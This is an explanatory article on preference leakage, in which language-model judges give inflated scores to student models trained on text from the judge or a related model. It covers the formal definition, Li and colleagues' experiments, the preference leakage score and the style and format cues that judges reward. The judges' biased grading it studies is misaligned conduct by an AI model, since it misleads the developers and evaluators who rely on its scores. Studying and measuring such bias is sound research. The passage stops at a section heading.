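# Preference Leakage: How Language-Model Judges Favor Models Trained on Their Outputs

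## Judges, students and the definition of preference leakage

Preference leakage is a bias in language models that grade answers, called judges. A judge tends to score another model too high when that model was trained on text written by the judge or by a related model. This situation is common because developers and researchers often use the same few strong models both to write training data and to grade the results.

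Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the bias in *Preference Leakage* and created it on purpose. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and trained Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, on the answers. They trained a second copy of Mistral-7B on answers that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote to the same prompts. GPT-4o then read both copies' answers to new questions and picked the better answer each time. On one question set, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 55.1% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged, and 36.8% when Gemini judged the same answers.

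### How a model judges

The practice took its present shape in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, described its main forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Either way, the prompt can include a reference solution to grade against. A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons it wins. Judges often favor the answer they read first, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

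Scoring answers individually requires fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, Zheng and colleagues expected individual scores to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge.

Language models became popular as judges because they agreed well with people. GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other. The paper that reported this opens with an illustration in which GPT-4 chooses an answer by Vicuna-13B over one by LLaMA-13B. The choice looks right, since LLaMA's answer repeats itself. But Li and colleagues count Vicuna among the models distilled from OpenAI's GPT series, so the judge in this early example was related to the winner, though a related judge can still be correct.

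### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude models without permission, notes that developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The training method determines what the student receives from the teacher.

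Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student directly on the teacher's text. Given a prompt x and the teacher's answer y, it adjusts the student's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer more probable. Training minimizes −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the answer. This objective treats a correct fact and a habit of writing in bullet points the same way, so the student learns to predict both.

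Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the student. The teacher doesn't have to write anything for the student to imitate. In Li and colleagues' DPO experiment, the teachers only labeled which of two responses was better.

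In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score can come from a program when the answer is checkable, as in arithmetic, or from a model judge, as in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). With a model judge, the student receives only the judge's scores, not its prose. Anthropic reports that one of the accused laboratories used Claude as a grader in training another model.

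A newer method, on-policy distillation, sits between imitation and reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a teacher's finished answers to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a novice rarely reaches. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token, much as a chess teacher might grade every move of a novice's own game. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats all of these methods as parts of one training toolkit, so a single student can be trained with several of them, with a different teacher each time.

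### Self-preference, family preference and preference leakage

A GPT-4o judge can show three kinds of bias, depending on whose answer it scores. Scoring its own answer above an equally good one from Gemini is self-preference. Overrating an answer by GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, is family preference. Overrating an answer by the Mistral-7B student trained on GPT-4o's answers is preference leakage. In this last case, the training text is the only link between judge and student, because GPT-4o did not write the answer being scored and OpenAI did not build the student.

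The words "equally good" matter because without them, a strong model that correctly ranks its own work first would count as biased. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference simply as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over other models'. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) add the condition that a reliable independent judge, such as a human expert, rates the outputs as equally good. Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem early, when they saw GPT-4 and Claude favor their own answers more than humans did. They declined to call it a bias, partly because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

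Family preference doesn't require a training link. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied it with a fixed panel in which no model judged its own output, and distinguished it from leakage, which arises in a training pipeline. Both biases can affect the same student model. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write training conversations for an AI coach for dental hygiene students, then fine-tuned two small models on them, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Their judges included a larger Granite, a larger Qwen and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It would be family preference if the Qwen judge overrated the Qwen student, and preference leakage if Claude overrated either student.

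This distinction determines which judges an evaluator should exclude. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, drops any judge that comes from the same vendor as the model under test. That rule keeps out family preference, but on its own it would still let GPT-4o grade a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a distillation study, excludes both the teacher's family and the student's family from its panel of judges.

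### The formal definition

Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, define preference leakage with three models:

- The data generator G is the teacher. Given a prompt x, it produces an answer y with probability P_G(y | x), and its answers make up the training set.
- The student S trains on that set and ends up with its own distribution over answers, P_S(y | x).
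- The judge J has a scoring function: S_J(y | x) is the score it gives to answer y for prompt x.

Leakage occurs when J's scores for the student are inflated because G and J are related. In slightly lighter notation than the paper's, the condition is

E[S_J(y | x)] > E[S_J′(y | x)], where G ~ J and G ≁ J′.

E stands for the average over prompts x and the student's answers y to them. G ~ J means that the teacher and the judge are related, and G ≁ J′ means that the teacher and a second judge, J′, are not. The definition also requires J′ to be about as good as J at assessing quality. Leakage occurs when the student scores higher on average with J than with J′, so a single verdict cannot show it.

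Both sides of the inequality concern the same student's answers, and this keeps the student's quality from passing for bias. Awuni and colleagues give a decomposition that makes the reason visible. They write the average support that judge j gives candidate c as

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc,

where μ is the overall level, a_j is the judge's general generosity, b_c is the candidate's general strength, and γ_jc is whatever this judge gives this candidate beyond that. Comparing two candidates under one judge leaves their difference in strength in the result, so a judge from a strong family looks biased merely for noticing that its family is strong. Comparing two judges on one candidate cancels b_c. Applied to the inequality above, the difference between the two sides becomes

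(a_J − a_J′) + (γ_JS − γ_J′S).

Only the second bracket can contain favoritism. The first is the difference in how leniently the judges score overall. It disappears in a balanced set of pairwise comparisons, because each comparison awards exactly one point and every judge therefore gives the same average score. In single-answer grading it remains and can be large. DeShong and colleagues had several judges score the same Granite student for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is related to the teacher, gave it an average of 0.880, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.730 and Google's Gemma gave it 0.927. Claude therefore satisfies the inequality when compared with GPT-6.1 Sol but not when compared with Gemma, though both are equally unrelated to the teacher.

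Comparing the student with a rival helps separate favoritism from a judge's general generosity. *CoEval* measures how much a same-family judge prefers its relative to a rival, then subtracts how much the other judges do. The same subtraction works for a teacher and its student. Suppose the related judge gives the student 8 and the rival 7, while an unrelated judge gives each of them 6. The judges' scores for the student differ by two points. The related judge prefers the student to the rival by one point and the unrelated judge has no preference, so one of the two points is apparent favor and the other is general generosity. The rival must have a different teacher, however. Both dental coaches had learned from Claude, so a bonus for Claude's students could have raised both scores and left the gap between them unchanged. DeShong and colleagues therefore checked whether the lead of Claude's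 scores over GPT-6.1 Sol's grew as the amount of Claude-written training data increased. No metric showed that pattern in both students. The opening experiment allows the subtraction because it has two students and two teachers, and both teachers judge. Its preference leakage score combines the resulting win rates.

The equal-competence clause matters because subtraction does not remove a difference in competence between the judges. Suppose the student answers a hard medical question correctly and the rival makes a subtle mistake. The related judge has enough medical knowledge to detect the mistake, but the unrelated judge does not and calls a tie. The related judge then correctly favors the student more than the unrelated judge does, in pairwise comparison as well as in scoring. The decomposition includes this skill in γ, along with any favoritism. The error can also run the other way. A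 related judge that is weaker than the unrelated one may miss good work by the student, which would hide a real bias.

The definition does not include a test for whether two judges are comparable. One way to check is to use human ratings. The statistical model in *Play Favorites* has separate terms for each judge's overall leniency and for how closely its scores follow human ratings, and it adjusts for both before estimating any extra favor. It is also hard to find an unrelated judge, since most developers do not publish what their models were trained on.

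### How a teacher and a judge can be related

Li and colleagues list three relations that the symbol ~ can denote. All three are between the teacher and the judge, not the student and the judge.

In the simplest case, the teacher and the judge are the same model. GPT-4o writes the training answers and also grades the student, as in the opening example. Whatever made GPT-4o write in a certain way then also affects how it grades.

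The second relation is inheritance, in which one of the two models is made by further training the other's weights or by training on the other's outputs. Li and colleagues tested inheritance across three generations. They trained a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers, trained a fresh copy of Mistral on that model's answers, and had GPT-4o grade the new copy, which was not trained on any text GPT-4o wrote. A judge can also inherit from a teacher. To save money, many evaluators train a small judge on verdicts by a large model such as GPT-4. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, describes how such a judge learns to prefer the large model's own answers. If the large model has also taught a student, the small judge may favor that student too.

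Finally, the teacher and the judge can belong to the same model family, with a common architecture and largely overlapping pretraining data. For example, GPT-4o might write the student's training answers and GPT-4 Turbo might grade the student. The dental coach is a recent case, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the teacher and Claude Sonnet 5.5 among the judges. This relationship is easily confused with family preference, in which the judge and the candidate belong to one family. Here the candidate may come from a different developer. Li and colleagues tested close and distant relatives of GPT-4o separately, using GPT-4 Turbo as the close one and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the distant one.

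### Beyond benchmarks

Researchers first noticed preference leakage on leaderboards, but it can arise wherever a model compares texts. When a model judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, its scores shape the next model. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for models that evaluate AI agents, the judge reads records of two agents' actions and chooses between them. *PADMÉ* found no systematic self-preference among judges that had produced some of the records, but it did not test how judges treat records from their own students. A model acting as mediator might also compare offers and arguments from two companies' agents, one of which may have learned to write from that model or a related one.

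## Experiments that train students on known teachers

Developers rarely publish what their models were trained on, so Li and colleagues trained the students themselves. The two students in each pair differed only in their teacher.

### Design

Li and colleagues randomly sampled 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions drawn from several older datasets. They gave these prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, which produced three training sets with the same prompts but different answers.

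Li and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning to two base models, Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B, which have about 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each training set, producing six students. They chose the pretrained versions, which can continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The chat versions might already have learned from another company's model, which would have made it harder to distinguish one teacher's influence from another's.

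The three teachers then served as judges. The students of each base model form three pairs, and every judge compared the answers in every pair, including the one without its own student. The questions came from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions in English, and its rankings of models closely match rankings from human votes on hard prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions and reduces the effect of answer length on the result. Judges could declare ties on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval 2.0.

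Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and the other models from 2024, so the results describe judges that are now several generations old.

### The preference leakage score

Li and colleagues summarize each pair of students in one number. Number the students 1 and 2. Let w₁ be the percentage of comparisons that student 1 wins when its own teacher judges, and v₁ the percentage it wins when the other teacher judges. Its average win rate under the two judges is

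A₁ = (w₁ + v₁) / 2,

and w₂, v₂ and A₂ are the same quantities for student 2.

The preference leakage score (PLS) measures how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds that average, as a fraction of the average, and takes the mean for the two students:

PLS = ½ × [(w₁ − A₁) / A₁ + (w₂ − A₂) / A₂].

In one example, the paper compares the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4o judged, its own student won 55.1% of the comparisons and Gemini's won 44.9%. When Gemini judged, its own student won 63.2% and GPT-4o's won 36.8%.

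- GPT-4o's student averages (55.1 + 36.8) / 2 = 45.95%. Its own teacher gave it 9.15 points more than that, which is 19.9% of the average.
- Gemini's student averages (63.2 + 44.9) / 2 = 54.05%. Its own teacher also gave it 9.15 points more, which is 16.9% of the average.

The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%.

The two students had to come out with the same 9.15 points. Without ties, one student's wins are the other's losses, so the four win rates contain only two independent numbers. Write d for the disagreement between the judges over the first student, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points, and m for that student's average win rate, here 45.95%. The whole formula then reduces to

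PLS = 25d / [m(100 − m)].

The score therefore rescales d, the disagreement between the two judges. It is almost equal to d when the students are evenly matched, and higher than d when one is much stronger. For example, the judges disagreed by only 16.9 points about the Mistral students of LLaMA and Gemini, but LLaMA's student won just 31% on average, so the score is 19.8%, higher than in the worked example.

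The 18.3-point disagreement could come from either judge or both. If the fair win rate for GPT-4o's student is 45.95%, each judge favored its own student by 9.15 points. If the fair rate is 36.8%, GPT-4o accounts for the entire gap, and if it is 55.1%, Gemini does. The score is 18.4% in all three cases.

There may also be no single fair rate. One teacher might write thorough answers and give them higher scores when judging, while the other does the same with brief answers. Each student would learn its teacher's style and score higher when that teacher is the judge, though neither standard is wrong. This would still matter to anyone choosing a judge, because the choice would decide which student wins. But it would not show that either student received a higher score than it deserved, which the definition of preference leakage requires.

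### Results by pair

Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the ICLR version, creating three more pairs. The table shows the PLS for each pair, in percent.

| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
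| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Four of the six pairs show a clear bias with both base models on both benchmarks. Both exceptions involve LLaMA, whose only clearly positive scores come from its pair with Gemini.

Scores are generally higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Much of the difference comes from the treatment of ties, though Li and colleagues suggest that harder questions or a different mix of question types might explain it. On Arena-Hard, the formula counts only outright wins, which lowers the win rates and makes the same gap a larger fraction of them. The first version of the paper, posted in February 2025, gives the tie shares for the original three judges. With GPT-4o as judge, for example,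 GPT-4o's Mistral student won 38.4% of its comparisons with Gemini's student, lost 27.0% and tied the rest. Counting each tie as half a win for both students lowers the Arena-Hard score for this pair from 28.7% to 17.7%, slightly below its AlpacaEval score. The average over the six original results falls from 17.3% to 12.9%, close to the AlpacaEval average of 13.2%, though individual pairs still differ between the benchmarks.

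Li and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be due to the choice of questions. They used a bootstrap, which draws new sets of questions at random from the original ones and recalculates the score each time. After 10,000 draws from the 500 Arena-Hard questions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was above zero with p < 0.001 for both base models. The score for LLaMA and Gemini was also above zero, with p < 0.001 for Qwen students and p < 0.01 for Mistral students, although the bootstrap table lists the Mistral score as 7.4% rather than the 13.1% in the main results. The scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA were not significantly above zero.

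These tests show that the judges disagree and that their disagreement tracks which model taught which student. They don't show which judge is right, and adding questions wouldn't help, because more data does little to change a judge's standards. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) illustrates this with judges from several providers. For judges that agreed well with human voters, 25 verdicts per pair of systems were enough to settle almost every pair with a clear human preference. For the other judges, a quarter or more of the pairs did not converge on the human result at any number of verdicts tested.

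The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the score. When Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts, the Mistral score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. The bias remained on both benchmarks, but since rewording alone can move a score by ten points, differences of a few points between experimental conditions mean little.

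### Which judge leans toward its student

Measuring how much each judge contributed requires an outside standard. Li and colleagues had three trained annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 randomly chosen AlpacaEval questions, with the majority deciding each case. The annotators agreed with one another 78.6% of the time on average. The table uses figures from the first version of the paper and gives the percentage of comparisons won by the student named first.

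| Students compared | Humans | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0 | 58.4 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA's against Gemini's | 36.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 62.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 76.2 |

In the first row, the human result falls between those of the two related judges. GPT-4o gave its own student 5.4 points more than the humans did, and Gemini gave its own student 12.8 points more. This suggests that both judges are biased and that Gemini contributed more than half of the disagreement. Gemini's gap with the humans was larger still, at 18.9 points, when its student faced LLaMA's. Against Gemini's student, LLaMA gave its own student 3.0 points more than the humans did, but against GPT-4o's student it gave 10.1 points less. Li and colleagues also conclude that Gemini has the strongest bias, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA.

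The evidence that a judge favors its own student is much stronger for Gemini than for GPT-4o. With only 100 questions, the human figure of 53% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Judges with no student in the comparison also disagreed with the humans. LLaMA differed by 3.6 points in the first row, GPT-4o by 10.0 in the second and Gemini by 14.2 in the third. GPT-4o's lean of five or six points toward its own student is no larger than this ordinary disagreement, and only Gemini's lean of 18.9 points clearly exceeds it.

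Human preferences are also just one of several standards. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the two larger Anthropic judges agreed less with public votes than cheaper judges did, possibly because larger models give more weight to correctness and casual voters give more weight to presentation. A judge that disagrees with the annotators could therefore be applying a stricter standard.

The unrelated judge, LLaMA, provides a second check on all 805 questions instead of 100. It was almost neutral between the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, with GPT-4o's student winning 49.5% of comparisons. Relative to LLaMA's results, GPT-4o favored its own student by 5.6 percentage points and Gemini favored its own by 12.7, which is very close to the split in the human comparison.

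The same check changes how to interpret the score for the LLaMA and Gemini pair. LLaMA's Mistral student won 39.5% when LLaMA judged and 22.6% when Gemini judged, which gives the high score of 19.8%. But it won 43.1% when GPT-4o judged, so LLaMA rated its own student lower than an unrelated judge did. The Qwen students show the same pattern, with 42.9% under LLaMA, 26.2% under Gemini and 50.1% under GPT-4o. The PLS divides the disagreement equally between the two judges, but all of it seems to come from Gemini. This would also explain why LLaMA has high scores only when paired with Gemini.

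Besides misplacing a bias when it is high, the PLS can hide one when it is near zero. In the last row of the table, both related judges rated GPT-4o's student above the human figure of 62%, and LLaMA rated it higher than GPT-4o did. On these 100 questions the PLS would be about −5%, although GPT-4o favored its own student by 5.8 points relative to the humans. The formula subtracts one judge's rating from the other's, so it removes any preference they share.

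The first version explains the near-zero score for GPT-4o and LLaMA by suggesting that GPT-4o prefers LLaMA's answers, and that this preference carries over to LLaMA's students and offsets GPT-4o's preference for its own. It cites older comparisons in which LLaMA-2 beat a group of other models 73.6% of the time when humans judged and 79.5% when GPT-4 judged. The difference is modest and involves older models, so it is weak evidence about GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. If the explanation is correct, though, a judge can favor a teacher's students because it prefers the way that teacher writes, even when it has no known connection to the teacher.

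More judges would make it easier to separate these effects. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, eleven models graded conversations by all eleven. After adjusting for each candidate's overall strength and each judge's overall leniency, the study found that every model favored itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for one small Qwen model. The same calculation on Li and colleagues' two-judge example would necessarily give both judges the same amount, 9.15 points. With eleven judges, the amounts can differ, and one unusual judge has less influence on the baseline for the rest.

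### Judges that are relatives of the teacher

In the experiments above, the judge and the teacher are the same model. To test judges and teachers that are only related, Li and colleagues reused the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini and varied the relationship on both sides at once. The table gives the PLS in percent.

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
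|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Teacher learned from judge, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Teacher learned from judge, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The two rows in which the teacher learned from the judge show the inheritance test, where the student is two generations away from the judge. GPT-4o judged a Mistral model that had learned from another Mistral model, which had learned from GPT-4o. Li and colleagues ran the same test with Gemini as the judge and original teacher. In one version the intermediate models answered the original prompts again, and in the other they answered new prompts from UltraFeedback.

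Adding an intermediate model between teacher and student barely weakened the judges' bias. On average it fell from 23.6% to 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts, and on AlpacaEval it rose. The result with new prompts is more informative because the intermediate model could not simply repeat memorized answers. An evaluator who excludes only the judges that taught a candidate directly would miss this indirect link, and the candidate's developer might not know about it either.

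In this test, the intermediate model and the final student both started from the same Mistral weights, which may have made the habits easier to pass on. It is unknown whether the bias would persist if the final student started from a different base model. Li and colleagues also tested only the case where the teacher descends from the judge, not the case where a small judge is trained on a larger model's verdicts.

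The family tests kept GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers but used related models as judges. The average score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to greater differences in architecture and training data between the judges and the teachers.

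The lower figure could also be due to GPT-3.5 Turbo being a much weaker model than GPT-4o. A judge that chose at random would give each student half of the wins, and two such judges would have a score of zero. Weak judges behave partly like random ones, so their scores shrink however closely they are related to the teacher. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of weaker judgment from that of a more distant relationship. An older related model that agrees well with human judges would be a better test.

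### Teacher text, student size and language

Real models seldom learn from a single teacher. Li and colleagues therefore kept the training set at 30,000 examples but took only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them from GPT-4o or Gemini. The rest were human-written examples in one series and answers from various other models in another.

The PLS rose with the share of the teacher's text in both series, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. Li and colleagues describe the relationship as directly proportional. If it is strictly proportional, the average score would be about 7% when the teacher supplies 30% of the examples, and between 2% and 3% when it supplies 10%. An effect that small would be hard to detect in a single experiment, given how much the prompt wording matters, but it could still affect a close contest between two leading models.

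These figures all come from supervised fine-tuning. In the DPO experiment, where the teachers wrote no answers, the average score was 5.2%.

The two versions of the paper reach opposite conclusions about student size. The first reported higher scores for Qwen-2.5-14B than for Mistral-7B and suggested that larger students better absorb a teacher's hidden preferences. But those models differ in much more than size. The ICLR version compares models within three families, again with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, and finds that smaller students generally have higher scores. Averaged across the two benchmarks, the score falls from 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 to 23.4% for the 8-billion version, and from 31.8% for the 0.6-billion version of Qwen-3 to 25.6% for the 14-billion version. The pattern is less regular for Qwen-2.5, where the score peaks at 35.4% with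 the 3-billion version.

Li and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn only the features that recur constantly, such as formatting, and that the judges reward these features. But the trend is weak: on AlpacaEval, where ties can't distort the result, the score drops by only 2 to 5 points from the smallest to the largest model in each family. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, so the trend gives little reason to expect the bias to vanish in the much larger models that companies deploy.

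The effect also appears in Chinese. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on Chinese answers and judged the students on Chinese versions of both benchmarks. The average score was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. However, only the Arena-Hard score rose, from 33.9% to 51.8%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 17.4% to 12.3%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the effect exists in Chinese than that it is larger there.

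### Kinds of question

A judge has less room for taste when a question has one correct answer. To test whether this limits the tilt, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the benchmark questions into types and calculated the PLS for each. The first version gives these figures:

| Question type | PLS (%) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7 |
| Business | 16.5 |
| Daily life | 17.2 |
| Science | 17.3 |
| Writing | 21.0 |
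| Other | 23.8 |
| Programming | 31.4 |

Mathematics has by far the lowest score. Li and colleagues conclude that subjective questions, which have more than one acceptable answer, produce more leakage, and they give programming and writing as examples. But they end the same passage by writing that leakage tends to be more significant for *objective* questions. This is probably a slip, because the figures for mathematics and writing fit the main conclusion.

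Programming questions have both subjective and objective elements. Many different programs can solve the same problem, and two coders may explain their work very differently, but an evaluator can often check whether a program works by running it. The judges here only read the answers. If a judge cannot easily tell whether code works, it may rely more on how the code looks. The high score would then reflect the difficulty of checking code more than any subjectivity in the question. Running the code as part of the evaluation would test this.

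Li and colleagues also categorized the judges' reasons for their verdicts. Scores ranged from 27.9% for verdicts that mentioned completeness to 32.4% for those that mentioned fairness and responsibility. The researchers interpret this as another difference between objective and subjective criteria. But the range is less than five points, and factuality, surely one of the more objective criteria, scored 29.2%, slightly above user satisfaction at 29.0%. The question types provide much stronger evidence of such a difference.

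### Evidence from newer models

The later experiments used newer students from Qwen-3, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were still the teachers and judges. The dental-coach study by DeShong and colleagues uses a different design to test for preference leakage in models from 2026. Its training sets contained 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If leakage occurred, Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol would widen as the training set grew.

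On a correctness scale from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Of the 14 results, covering seven quality measures for each student, three moved clearly in the direction that leakage predicts, six moved clearly in the opposite direction, and five showed no clear change. DeShong and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support a bias toward Claude's students.

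This is a weaker test than Li and colleagues'. Even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's text, so the students may have picked up Claude's habits before the first measurement. Li and colleagues varied the share of training text that came from a teacher, which is more likely to reveal an effect. All the judges also saw Claude's own answer as a reference when they scored correctness and completeness, which could have led GPT-6.1 Sol to reward resemblance to Claude too and hidden a difference between the judges. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an outlier on several measures, so it is a poor baseline. The study is a reason to doubt that leakage appears in every setting, but it doesn't show what a direct repetition with the same models would find.

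*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, tests a related bias with a stronger design. For each judge, it measures how much more the judge prefers a related model's answers than humans do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated control judges. By this measure, GPT-5 favored answers by GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. Both estimates are clearly above zero. They measure family preference rather than leakage, but they show that newer judges still favor the writing of related models, and a student that learned to write that way could benefit. Adding students with known teachers to the same design would measure leakage against both human ratings and unrelated judges, which the PLS does not do.

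## What students inherit that judges respond to

A judge receives a question and two answers without the names of the models that wrote them. If Gemini favors its own student's answer, it must be responding to some feature of the text that the student picked up from Gemini's answers during training. Gemini must also reward that feature more than other judges do. The feature could be visible, such as headings or tone, or it could be a statistical pattern that no reader would notice.

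### Style, format and wording

To test the effect of visible features, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers before judging, keeping the content but neutralizing one kind of feature. Style here includes tone, sentence rhythm and punctuation, while wording means the choice of synonyms and the order of phrases. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. The table gives the PLS in percent.

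| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT-4o and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Style removed | 9.0 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Format removed | 9.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Wording removed | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |

Removing style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini roughly in half, and removing format cut it by almost as much. For LLaMA and Gemini, each of these changes cut the score by less than a quarter, and changing the wording made almost no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that judges rely heavily on style and format and much less on wording. The evidence that visible features play a role is stronger than the evidence for this ranking, because the three rewritten versions differ by only about two points for GPT-4o and Gemini, while rewording the judge's instructions can move a score by ten.

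The three reductions for GPT-4o and Gemini add up to 22.5 points, more than the original score, so the effects of the rewrites probably overlap. One likely reason is that Qwen wrote every new version, which would give both students' answers some of Qwen's habits, whichever feature it was removing. Having Qwen paraphrase the answers without targeting any feature would show how much of the drop comes from Qwen's rewriting alone.

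Even after the most effective rewriting, about half of the score remained for GPT-4o and Gemini, and more than three quarters remained for LLaMA and Gemini. Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, so it is unknown how much would remain if they removed all three together. Some of what remained may be style that Qwen failed to remove. Some may be content that a faithful rewriting would preserve, such as which points an answer covers, how many examples it gives or how cautious its advice is.

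The unchanged answers may also help explain why the score in the family tests fell to about 3% with judges from older series than the teachers. Gemini 2.0 also belongs to a different series from the teacher, Gemini 1.5, but it is newer, and the score was still 17.5%. This supports the suspicion that the earlier scores fell more because the older judges were weaker at judging than because they were distant from the teachers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-4o was still judging its own student.

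Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found a similar effect of style on self-preference. They compared how often a judge chose its own answers over another model's with how often a panel of other models chose them. They then had DeepSeek-V3, which they left out of the panel, rewrite both models' answers in the same style. With answers in an "attractive" style, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. With humorous answers, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points. Style therefore seems to explain much of Llama's bias but less of Qwen's.

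Most judges share some formatting preferences. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study, paired answers with the same content, one with markdown (simple markup for headings, bold text and bullet points) and one without. Four of five judges strongly preferred the markdown version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

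A preference that all judges share equally cannot produce preference leakage, because a student with good formatting would gain as much from an unrelated judge as from a related one. But GPT-4o was nearly neutral about markdown, while Google's two judges had the strongest preference for it. If Gemini's student had learned to use more markdown than GPT-4o's student, it would gain more from Gemini than from GPT-4o. This might help explain why Gemini favored its own student more than GPT-4o favored its own. Counting the headings and bullet points in the two students' answers would be an easy first check.

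Students also learn habits that are harder to see than formatting. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students reproduced their teachers' typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, even after the researchers removed format cues. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a coding agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work had inherited Claude's full vocabulary of actions. A judge that compares records of agents' work could respond to such habits, although the study did not test this.

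### Recognition

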